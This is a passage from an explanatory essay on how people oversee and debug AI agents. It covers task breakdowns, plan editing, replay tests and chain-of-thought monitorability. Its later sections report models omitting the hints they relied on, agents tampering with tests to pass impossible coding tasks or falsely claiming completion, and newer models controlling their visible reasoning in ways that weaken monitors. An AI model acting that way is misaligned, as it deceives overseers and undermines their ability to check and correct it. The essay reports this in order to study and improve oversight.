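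Every program in the trial was faulty, and participants had to debug it. The results show that people can repair known failures faster, but not that they would notice a failure nobody had told them about. Wen and colleagues also did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

### How small the steps should be

Small steps are easier to check individually, but there are more of them to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants worked with a log that listed every action, with summaries in between. Most found it wordy and repetitive. Five of the ten completed attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website went wrong, as did ten of the twelve completed attempts to work out how much a family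 would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the cart contained only two.

Larger steps can hide this sort of error. In the second study, people used three different summaries of the agent's work to judge whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process, and the most with a summary organised around what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process was "reasonable". The flowchart drew attention to the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when the steps are carried out badly.

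For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface. These figures are rough because the study had only twelve participants, but a clearer display may make people feel they have checked something when they haven't.

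Sabouri and colleagues divided PISTA's work into steps by consequence rather than length. PISTA pauses when it changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups the smaller operations needed for that change into the same step. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and the range of cells it reads from, without having to look through 500 highlighted cells. Participants in an earlier trial had complained that very fine steps interrupted them and that large ones were hard to interpret.

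This rule works only if the agent's consequential decisions become steps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user, such as an assumption it made because the instructions were incomplete. In the drug trial, the decision to count only patients who stayed to the end might be one line of a calculation, but it should be its own step because it reverses the conclusion.

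### Answering subtasks in isolation

An agent can answer all its subquestions in one continuous piece of writing, or answer each one separately, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared these two methods and also tested ordinary chain of thought, the text a language model writes as it works towards an answer.

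One example question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first writes two subquestions, one about when each band formed. To keep the subquestions isolated, it answers each in a separate copy of the prompt, giving 1996 and 2004. It can then write further subquestions that use those answers. When it has enough information, it receives the original question again, with all the subquestions and answers, and gives its final choice.

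The researchers measured faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they had the model add a mistake to a step of its reasoning, continue from there, and answer the question again. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably isn't relying much on that reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning the researchers looked at, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside its stated reasoning had influenced its answers.

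| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by a corrupted step | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions answered together | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered in isolation | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering each subquestion in isolation made the final answer depend more on the written steps and less on the user's suggestion. Accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower than with chain of thought, but still slightly higher than the 79.7% scored by a model that saw worked examples and answered without writing any reasoning. Writing a list of subquestions was not enough to reduce the effect of a wrong suggestion, since the model that answered its subquestions together lost more accuracy than the one using ordinary chain of thought.

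The protection arises because a model that receives only "Did chance decide which patients got the drug?" doesn't see the user's stated opinion that the drug works. Accuracy drops because the model can't see useful context either. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes repeated them unchanged instead of rewording them. This is a small, measurable case of the loss that Dai predicted.

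Isolation also leaves two steps exposed to the user's opinion. The model that writes the subquestions has seen that opinion and could leave out a subquestion that might count against it, such as how many patients dropped out. The model that gives the final answer also sees the original question, and can ignore sub-answers that don't fit the opinion. A second kind of bias, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods, so that test couldn't show whether isolation reduces it. The experiment used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a single model from the Claude 1.3 generation, so the percentages don't indicate how faithful current models are.

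### Seeing the plan before or during the work

A mistake is easiest to fix before the agent has acted on it. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser page for agents that normally run in a text window. The page shows the agent's whole plan as a set of cards, which the user can edit, reorder or delete before the agent acts.

In one walk-through, a user asks the coding agent Claude Code to plan the training of a small image-recognition model. In the text window, the agent asks which software library to use without showing the later steps. On the AgentClick page, the user sees every stage and adds instructions to save the model every ten rounds and keep the graphics processor at least 90% busy. The agent then follows the edited plan. Zhuang and colleagues present this and two other walk-throughs as illustrations, not as a controlled user study. The walk-throughs show that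 the software can pass a user's corrections to the agent, but they don't show that people make better corrections when using it.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled study in which 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. One group could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A second group could supervise the execution by approving each action, commenting on it or replacing it with their own. A third group could do both, and a fourth had to accept whatever the agent did. Three of the agent's six plans were correct and three were flawed.

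Users could fix flawed plans and errors in execution by taking part. The agent worked well when it had a good plan and users were involved in carrying it out. But in some tasks, letting users edit the plan made it worse. Taking part also required considerable mental effort and left users less confident in their decisions.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan and each result. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated when someone trusted a plan that experts had given full marks or distrusted one that experts had marked down. For results, they compared trust with whether the result was correct. Neither editing the plan nor supervising the execution improved calibration. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Their measure is strict, since a plan could lose marks for putting two actions into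 one step, which this agent couldn't handle, and a user who trusted such a plan had mainly missed a technical rule. Still, the study gives little reason to think that people who edit a plan become good at knowing when to trust it.

Some faults also become visible only after the work starts. The drug trial's plan might look complete until the agent opens the patient records and finds the drop-outs. An overseer who approved the four checks in advance would then need another chance to change them.

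In the spreadsheet study, Sabouri and colleagues first gave eight people a simple version of the agent that made a plan, paused after each step, described what it had done, and let them correct that step alone. The task was to work out what a food warehouse should order. Participants said the steps made the work easier to verify, but they often couldn't find out why the agent had chosen those steps. One complained that it didn't explain why it had picked one of several options. Five were reluctant to edit a step because they couldn't predict what the edit would change later. Participants were also often unsure what to question, and all of them wanted a "second pair of eyes".

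The full version of PISTA adds explanations, follow-up questions and suggestions for what to ask. It also lists decisions the user may want to make before work begins, such as how to treat missing values. When an edit affects later steps, PISTA creates a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can compare the two. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a version without these features that changed the spreadsheet directly and summarised what it had done.

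Participants completed about the same share of the required parts with PISTA (53%) as without it (50%). With PISTA, they found slightly more problems per session (2.12 compared with 1.75), and their prompts were less than half as long because they could correct one step without restating the whole task. They also described what the agent had done more fully, making an average of 4.38 relevant points compared with 2.94.

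Sabouri and colleagues' results support the claim that people understood the operations better and found them easier to steer, but not the broader claim that taking part in the work helps people trust an agent appropriately. Participants trusted PISTA more although they completed hardly any more of the task, and one said they no longer felt the need to check as thoroughly. The study also didn't test whether PISTA's explanations gave the real reasons for its choices. Explanations that don't give the real reasons wouldn't resolve the complaint from the first trial, which was that the agent gave no reason.

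Outside the laboratory, people may not watch at all. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time. They gave the agents small tasks and mostly reviewed the finished output. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an earlier study in which four software engineers became less attentive as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. It also cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers, in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they could correct them. Pausing at every step therefore relies on attention that people may not sustain, which is another reason to pause only at consequential decisions.

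### When the visible steps do not drive the behaviour

The main danger is that a breakdown written for the reader may not be the one the agent follows. The overseer can then correct every visible step without changing anything important about how the agent behaves.

How likely this is depends on what the steps do. In the book experiment, the model has access to the whole novel only through its lower-level summaries, so changing a summary changes the next round's input. PISTA's formulas are similar, because the displayed formula is the one that fills the cells. But PISTA's explanation of why it chose that formula is only text, and could be wrong without affecting the spreadsheet.

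GPT-4 wrote each contest program before it was divided into pieces. Wen and colleagues checked that the divided program gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so repairing the pieces also repairs the program. But the pieces don't show how GPT-4 arrived at its mistake, and repairing them wouldn't stop it from repeating the mistake in the next program. Asking GPT-4 to write in separate pieces from the start reduced the share of fully correct programs from 18.3% to 16.7%.

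Suppose the overseer of the drug trial adds a fifth check to the agent's plan, asking how many patients left each group. The agent gives the correct numbers but still concludes that the result deserves trust. It may have combined the five answers badly, or it may have formed its verdict from the whole report, as a distilled model might, and written the checks to accompany it. The overseer can test this by running the final step several times with different drop-out figures. If the verdict never changes, the fifth check has no influence on it.

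The overseer could also redesign the final step so that it receives only the five answers, not the report. The verdict would then have to come from the checks, but the agent would lose any useful information in the report that the five questions didn't cover.

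## Finding the step that went wrong

An overseer who knows that an agent's final answer is wrong can look for the fault by working down through the subtasks, much as programmers trace a bad result back through the functions that produced it. The overseer needs a record of each subtask's answer and must be able to tell whether those answers are right.

### Searching from the top down

The search goes like this:

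1. Start with a task that has a wrong answer.
2. Check the answers to its subtasks.
3. If one of them is wrong, move to that subtask and go back to step 2.
4. If all of them are right, stop. The fault is in how the agent broke this task down or in how it combined the sub-answers.
5. If the wrong answer belongs to a subtask that has no subtasks of its own, stop. The agent simply got that answer wrong.

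In the drug trial, the top task is to decide whether the result deserves trust, and the agent's "yes" is wrong. The overseer checks the four sub-answers, finds them all correct, and stops at step 4. They can then ask whether anyone could have reached the right conclusion from those four answers alone. If so, the agent combined them badly. Here nobody could, because a trial with no drop-outs would give the same four answers and would deserve trust, so the fault is in the breakdown. The overseer now knows which list of sub-questions is incomplete, but still has to work out that the missing question is about drop-outs.

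Earlier language models often reached wrong conclusions from correct sub-answers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 measurement by Press and colleagues in which a model that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

The search saves a lot of work in a large tree. A tree with four subtasks per task and three levels below the top task has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 tasks. If it contains a single fault, the overseer checks at most four sub-answers at each level, or 12 in total. With six levels, 24 checks would be enough for 5,461 tasks. In general, a tree with b subtasks per task and d levels below the top task needs at most b × d checks to find a single fault, while the number of tasks grows roughly as bᵈ.

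But the overseer has to pick the right branch at every level. If they do so 90% of the time, and mistakes at different levels are independent, they have a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of following the whole path correctly over three levels. Over six levels this drops to about 53%. To get through three levels 95% of the time, they would need to be right about 98% of the time at each level. An overseer who wrongly moves down into a subtask that was fine will also find that all its sub-answers are right, conclude that its breakdown is faulty, and start repairing something that works.

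### Several faults, and answers that nobody can judge alone

If two sub-answers are wrong, fixing one may leave the final answer wrong, and the overseer may conclude that the fix was a mistake. Faults can also cancel out. Suppose the agent does calculate improvement rates for everyone who started the drug trial, but a counting error adds ten points to both groups, giving 52% on the drug and 57.5% on the placebo. The placebo still comes out 5.5 points ahead, so the verdict is right and nobody looks for an error. If someone later corrects only the placebo figure, to 47.5%, the verdict becomes wrong because the drug now appears to win, even though the correction was right.

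Some answers are wrong only because the subtask received faulty input. In Wu and colleagues' book experiment, for instance, a summary could match its input and still carry an error from an earlier round. An overseer who checked it only against that input would blame the wrong step, so the overseer has to compare summaries with the book itself. When subtasks feed one another, a wrong answer may also come from an earlier subtask at the same level, so the overseer has to follow those connections as well as the branches.

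With a distilled model, there may be no record to search at all.

### Can a tree learn from its mistakes as a network does?

The 2018 discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* considered a harder version of the problem, in which the system has to find its own faults. Wei Dai asked how iterated amplification would learn from a translation customer who sent back badly translated sentences. In a neural network, gradient descent uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect it. Dai saw no obvious equivalent for a tree of tasks, where the person answering the pieces stays the same and nothing shows which piece to change.

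William Saunders first suggested running several versions of a question in parallel, with different approaches or random seeds. Dai replied that this fails when everybody shares the mistake. If the whole field of linguistics is wrong about something, everyone in the system is wrong about it too, and random variation won't supply the right concept. Saunders agreed, and thought that recovering in the middle of the work might require reinventing linguistics, but that the system might still recover once someone reported that the final answer was wrong.

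The system would then need to find the subtask responsible. Saunders proposed designing the tree so that a wrong word can be traced to the subtask that produced it, and from there to that subtask's inputs. Dai responded with the example of translating an ambiguous sentence into a language that forces a choice between its two meanings. One large subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is in context, and another does the same for the second. If the system chooses wrongly, the error could be anywhere in either subtree. A programmer debugging translation software would use their feel for the language to judge whether a function's output made sense, and trace further down if it didn't. Dai doubted that a system made of people who each see a small piece could debug itself this way. It would seem to need an even bigger tree to debug the first one, which is already exponentially large.

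Saunders then changed the question people would ask at each step. Starting from a task whose right answer they knew, they would ask how to change each sub-answer to make the task's answer more correct, then do the same one level down. He thought this resembled backpropagation and might even improve on it, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, while a person who understands the step may be able to foresee the effect of a large one.

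Dai objected that backpropagation spreads an error over every part of a network instead of following the one path most responsible. Suppose a task averages four scores of 8, and the right average is 6. Lowering all four scores to 6 fixes it, but so does lowering one of them to 0, and knowing the correct average isn't enough to tell which scores were wrong. Dai also worried that tracing every possibility would take exponential time, and that the fault might be in the task itself rather than in its sub-answers. Saunders answered that the system would visit each task once and do a fixed amount of work there, so going back through the tree would take about as long as the original run. It might have to go back several times. To make the tasks themselves correctable, he suggested including a written method for every operation in the information the system looks up, so that a correction could change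 the method too.

Steps that apply a strict rule cause more trouble. If the rule is "answer yes only when all four sub-answers are yes", no sub-answer can change slightly, and changing any one to "no" would correct a mistaken "yes". Saunders's default was to adjust all the inputs and let later rounds repair any damage. This works in practice for networks, but he conceded that it might be harder here. Trying combinations takes exponential time unless somebody understands the step well enough to rule most of them out.

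Asking what change would fix the verdict can also lead an overseer to replace a true answer with a false one. In the drug trial, all four sub-answers are true, but changing any one of them to a false answer would produce the correct verdict. An overseer therefore has to check whether each answer is true before asking whether changing it would help.

Christiano didn't expect to use a mechanism like this, though he was unsure what the right one would be. He proposed adding each mistake to a store of past experience and trusting the process that makes decisions from that store. The aim would be to make fewer errors than an ordinarily trained agent, instead of making the same errors and correcting them in the same way. Dai asked what would happen if the people lacked a concept such as implicature, what a speaker suggests without saying it. He argued that the system would have to invent the concept,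 and that a system able to do so could presumably do science in general. Christiano answered that an ordinarily trained agent copes without doing scientific research, and that amplification should use whatever mechanism that agent uses. This would involve some trial and error, which he thought people should minimize and treat with caution.

An agent that stores its experience still has to find what caused a failure. Saunders imagined a system that breaks a vase because it lacks the information that vases are breakable. To record the useful lesson, it must first identify that gap as the cause. If it records everything unedited, it has to search the whole store for every later decision, which he thought was too slow.

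The participants didn't settle the question, and they were arguing about a system that nobody had built. An overseer of a single agent can look at the whole task and use their own judgement, so they are better placed than the people in Dai's example. But Dai's point about missing concepts still applies fully to the overseer, because even a perfect search would only lead them to the incomplete list.

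### People debugging the tree

The non-profit Ought went on to test the kind of debugging that Dai attributed to programmers. Reppert and colleagues built systems that answer questions about scientific papers by making many separate calls to a language model. They improved each one by repeating five steps:

1. Write a minimal breakdown.
2. Run it on papers for which the right answers are available.
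3. Score the results.
4. Look through the record of each failure to find the subtask that caused it.
5. Improve that subtask, for example by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its instructions.

They then return to the second step with the improved breakdown.

One system had to describe the placebo used in a medical trial. Its first breakdown had two subtasks, finding the most relevant section of the paper and extracting the placebo from it. When an answer was wrong, a developer could see whether the system had chosen the wrong section or misread the right one. A possible improvement was to list every experiment in the paper first, then ask whether each one used a placebo. To make inspecting the subtasks practical, Reppert and colleagues wrote ICE, a program that displays all the calls as a tree. Selecting a call shows its exact inputs and outputs.

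| Task | Accuracy of the simpler system | Accuracy after the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These scores come from papers the developers had set aside for testing, so they don't just reflect repairs to known failures. But they combine the effect of finding faults with the effect of every later improvement. Most of the task breakdowns helped by letting the model handle long papers better. Models of that period struggled with long texts, so a current model might gain less.

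The developers had also written most of the breakdown themselves and always had the correct answer, two advantages that an overseer of an opaque agent may lack. Reppert and colleagues hoped the process would eventually run automatically, with models doing the diagnosis.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

A model can easily produce a convincing account of why an agent failed. Researchers have usually graded such accounts by comparing them with a step that a person or another model marked as decisive. That mark is itself a judgement, and in some datasets a diagnoser can score well without reading anything. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing tests.

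Canale and Soulis graded diagnoses by trying them out. Their agents were small language models that paid compensation for late deliveries and handled product recalls in the simulated back office of an online shop. A program compared the shop's final records with the correct ones, down to the cent. The researchers kept 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each, from tasks that agents failed repeatedly.

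Thirteen models of various sizes then acted as diagnosers. Each read a whole run, knowing that it had failed but not why, and named one step to replace and one new action. The software removed most free text from the new action so that the diagnoser couldn't pass instructions to the agent. It then restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue on its own. It did this five times.

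An agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. To allow for this, the software also restored the same state and repeated the agent's *original* action, again with five continuations. Canale and Soulis call this a placebo. The score for changing step t to the new action a′ is

causal repair = (success rate after a′) − (success rate after the original action)

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the new action and in one of five after its original action, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The placebo runs, which keep the original action, matter because agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing. Without a placebo, researchers would attribute those successes to the fix.

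Of the 13 models tested as diagnosers, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. The ranking means little because no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their top reasoning effort. With more effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 47.4.

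In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the program marked its email as missing or incomplete. Nine of the diagnosers changed the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five runs for seven of them and in four of five for the other two, compared with one in five after its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the step before, raising a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five runs, although it had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its own refund. Five runs are too few to be sure that the change did harm. If it made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the runs with the original refund about one time in twelve. But the change didn't fix the problem, even though it came from a capable model and was only one step away from the step most others chose.

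Agreement about the faulty step also did not predict repair well. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the runs, more often than any other diagnoser, yet it ranked eighth in causal repair. Across two attempts, even a single model, GPT-6 Luna, picked the same step only 74% of the time.

Some of the failures were omissions like the one in the drug trial. In the hardest tasks, part of the information was in photographs or codes attached to an order, and in 17 of the 33 failures on these tasks the agent never opened an attachment. These failures were easier to repair (50.2 points on average) than those in which the agent had looked at the images (27.6 points). The diagnosers only needed to make the agent open an attachment, and even models that couldn't read images did well. The attachments were listed for the diagnosers, whereas nobody had listed drop-outs for the statistician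 in the drug trial. So a diagnoser can notice a missing subtask, at least when it has such a list and knows that the run failed.

Runs with several faults were much harder to repair. When the checking program found three or more kinds of error in the final records, the average repair was 13.4 points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis explain that some failures combine independent mistakes that a single action can't fix.

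Knowing that a run has failed also seems to help. In a second test, models watched runs live, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on this test, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same runs after they had failed. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

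A successful replay may not show where the fault began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an overseer can fix the outcome by correcting either step. But correcting the amount at step 40 helps only this customer and doesn't stop the agent from habitually skipping the policy. To correct the breakdown, an overseer should find the earliest change that works, then check that the agent carries on correctly from there. The results come from one simulated shop, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the method is better established than the scores.

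### Corrections that damage a good plan

A critic asked to find faults may find one in a plan that has none. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate the average timeframe of early predictions about AI. It had gathered phrases such as "5-15 years" for Claude Shannon, and correctly planned to convert them into numbers with an extraction tool. The critic suggested that the agent save time by estimating midpoints itself, which sounded sensible but removed a subtask the agent needed. The revised step skipped the tool, treated the extraction as already done, and used numbers that appeared nowhere in the agent's material.

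This is a single worked case, but Sun and colleagues also measured how often revision helped. Six open-weight models planned a task, received a review and revised their work. The reviewer was either the model itself or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and worked either with or without a list of six common types of error.

Reviews were very useful for complete plans. With an outside critic and the list of errors, one model's share of correct plans rose from 22% to 60%. When the agent only had to choose its next action, self-review lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by as much as 16.7 percentage points. An outside critic raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 and left it unchanged in the other. These are averages, so a critic that raised accuracy may still have made some correct steps wrong. Reviews may have been less useful for next actions because most of these were already right, so a review had more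 chances to do harm. For five of the six models, at least two thirds of next actions were correct before any review, compared with fewer than a third of complete plans.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether better-looking plans led to better results. Three models each wrote a plan, revised it once after a critique, and carried out both versions under the same conditions. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a model judge rated 35% of GPT-4o's original plans and 65.5% of its revised plans as correct. GPT-4o's average reward for carrying them out rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but all three models showed a large rise in judged plan quality and a modest one in results, so an overseer who read only the plans would probably have expected the results to improve more.

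### Testing a repair on the drug trial

An overseer can apply the same kind of test to the drug trial by making one change, rerunning the agent several times, and comparing the results with reruns without the change. Running the agent on a second version of the trial, identical except that nobody dropped out, also helps. The table shows results an overseer might see.

| Correction | Verdict with the drop-outs | Verdict if nobody dropped out |
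|---|---|---|
| None | Trust | Trust |
| "Check again that chance assigned the patients" | Trust | Trust |
| "Be more sceptical of trial reports" | Don't trust | Don't trust |
| "Ask how many patients left each group, and why" | Don't trust | Trust |

Each of these corrections sounds reasonable. Rechecking how patients were randomly assigned changes nothing, because the agent had already got that step right. Telling the agent to be more sceptical reverses the mistaken verdict but also makes it reject a sound trial. An overseer who looked only at the failed case would count that correction as a success. Only the question about drop-outs leads to the right verdict on both trials.

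Such tests are easy to run when the agent only reads a report and writes an answer. An agent that has emailed customers or altered a live database is harder to rerun, so the overseer would need a copy of the environment from before the mistake. The overseer also needs to know the right verdict for each case tested, and may have to work it out by hand.

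## What the agent's stated reasons and its internals reveal

A replay can show that adding a question about drop-outs corrects the drug-trial verdict, but not why the agent left that question out. The reason affects what the overseer should do next. If the agent has never learnt that drop-outs matter, one instruction may be enough. If it stopped looking because the manufacturer's summary described the trial as sound, the problem is its trust in summaries, which could cause errors in other checks. The overseer can look for the reason in the text the agent writes or in the numbers inside the model.

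### Testing a stated reason

The standard test of a stated reason is to run a model on the same question with and without some factor, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. If the answer changes but the factor isn't mentioned, the explanation has left out part of what produced the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study used similar logic, since position affected which pair people chose but no one gave it as a reason. For the drug trial, the overseer could delete the manufacturer's summary and run the agent again.

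Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. Some of the six kinds of hint were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others would be improper to use, such as an answer that somebody had obtained by breaking into a computer system. Among the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers counted how often its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint, and adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

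Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the improper hints, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Claude's rate was 44% lower, in relative terms, on graduate-level science questions than on an easier set. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made acknowledgements more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones.

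Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The hints were also very easy to use. A model can copy an answer from its prompt without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the copying. Dhoot ran a hint test on eleven models and found that they readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint was useful only after some computation, they wrote the computation out.

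*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, gives a reason to expect this. A reasoning model that can't do a long calculation in one pass has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back. Later steps depend on that text, so someone who reads it sees part of the calculation.

An agent can leave out a subtask without working through any steps. Its text may show in detail how it checked that the drug was assigned at random, because that check took several steps, but include nothing about its failure to count the drop-outs. The hint experiments didn't test omitted subtasks, but they suggest that the chain of thought will be a better guide to faults in the agent's answers than to faults in how it breaks down the task.

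### What a monitor can predict from the text

An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that overseers don't usually need the text to match the model's whole reasoning process, only to let a monitor (a person or another model) predict a particular property of what the agent does, such as whether it relied on a hint. This is *monitorability*, and it depends on the reader as well as the agent, because a monitor that can't read French can't use a faithful explanation written in French.

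Their score for monitorability multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose the manufacturer's summary influenced 100 of an agent's verdicts on drug trials but not another 100. A monitor reads the chains of thought, flags 80 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.25.

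Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. If the summary influenced only 10 verdicts in 1,000, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but have a monitorability score of zero. As long as the two rates stay the same, the score doesn't change with how often an agent shows the behaviour, so it can be used to compare different agents.

In a real hint test, nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time without a hint. When given the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of every 85 of those answers, or 94%. But an experimenter sees only the rise from 25% to 85%, which shows that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85, or 71%. The researchers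 therefore give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the answers that match the hint. This is lenient, since a monitor could miss almost a quarter of the influenced answers in this example and still get full marks. The estimate becomes noisy when a hint has little effect, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a way to filter out such cases.

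Hint tests are one of three kinds of evaluation in the study. The second kind uses tasks whose outcome reveals the agent's behaviour. If a coding task is impossible but the agent's program passes the tests, the agent must have tampered with them, and the researchers check whether the monitor can tell. The third kind, process evaluation, comes closest to checking a task breakdown because it concerns the steps the agent took. It uses problems with hard-to-guess answers that experts knew only a few ways to solve.

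One of these problems concerns a muon, a particle that lives for two millionths of a second on average and travels 1,000 metres in the laboratory before it decays. Dividing distance by time gives a speed faster than light, so a correct solution has to use relativity. Experts listed three ways of doing this. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text. The method works only where experts can list all the routes, and it can't rule out one that nobody has thought of. It also reveals little about wrong answers, because a model may follow a valid route and make an arithmetic mistake.

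OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises results from 13 evaluations of this sort. Most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability over two of OpenAI's large training runs.

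Some properties were much harder to detect than others. Monitorability was very low on a task that asked models to judge whether the writer of a personal anecdote had behaved badly. The researchers varied whether the user was the writer, or what the user thought, and the monitor had to find signs that this had swayed the verdict. An overseer who tells an agent that a drug looks promising, then reads its reasoning for signs of flattery, faces much the same problem. Guan and colleagues also found cases that no monitor could have caught in tasks where the agent only had to claim that it had finished, because a false claim of that kind takes hardly any reasoning.

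The researchers also questioned the agent afterwards, asking, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor, especially when the first chain of thought was short, but the chain of thought the agent wrote while preparing its answer helped more than the answer itself. An overseer who asks "Why did you choose these four checks?" should therefore read that chain of thought too, if the system makes it available. At the time of the study, several companies showed outsiders only a summary of their models' chains of thought.

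### Monitorability during 2026

These fairly encouraging results came from models such as GPT-5 Thinking and OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have since replaced. OpenAI warned at the time that much larger training runs might give a different result. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) reports on what has changed. It assesses monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well a model can reason without writing a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

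Models that predict ordinary text better before any further training also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. The first trend follows from the hint experiments. If models write down what they can't work out in one pass, a model that can work out more in one pass needs to write less. Recent models can also alter their visible reasoning much more readily than earlier ones, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported of GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers caution that this ability alone is not evidence of an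 intention to deceive.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition of monitorability that covers actions, outputs and any other available evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published the same day, reports on pre-release tests of leading models. Many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

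The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that improved monitorability in three test models. The researchers had deliberately made these models' chains of thought less informative, so it is not yet known whether the method would work as well on a leading model that became harder to monitor during ordinary training.

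An overseer therefore can't assume that last year's results apply to the current agent. A small test of that agent, in which the overseer adds and removes factors, is better evidence than a published score for an older model.

### Looking inside the model

When a language model reads a drug-trial report, each layer of its network turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. Three of their methods are relevant to explaining why an agent chose a particular subtask.

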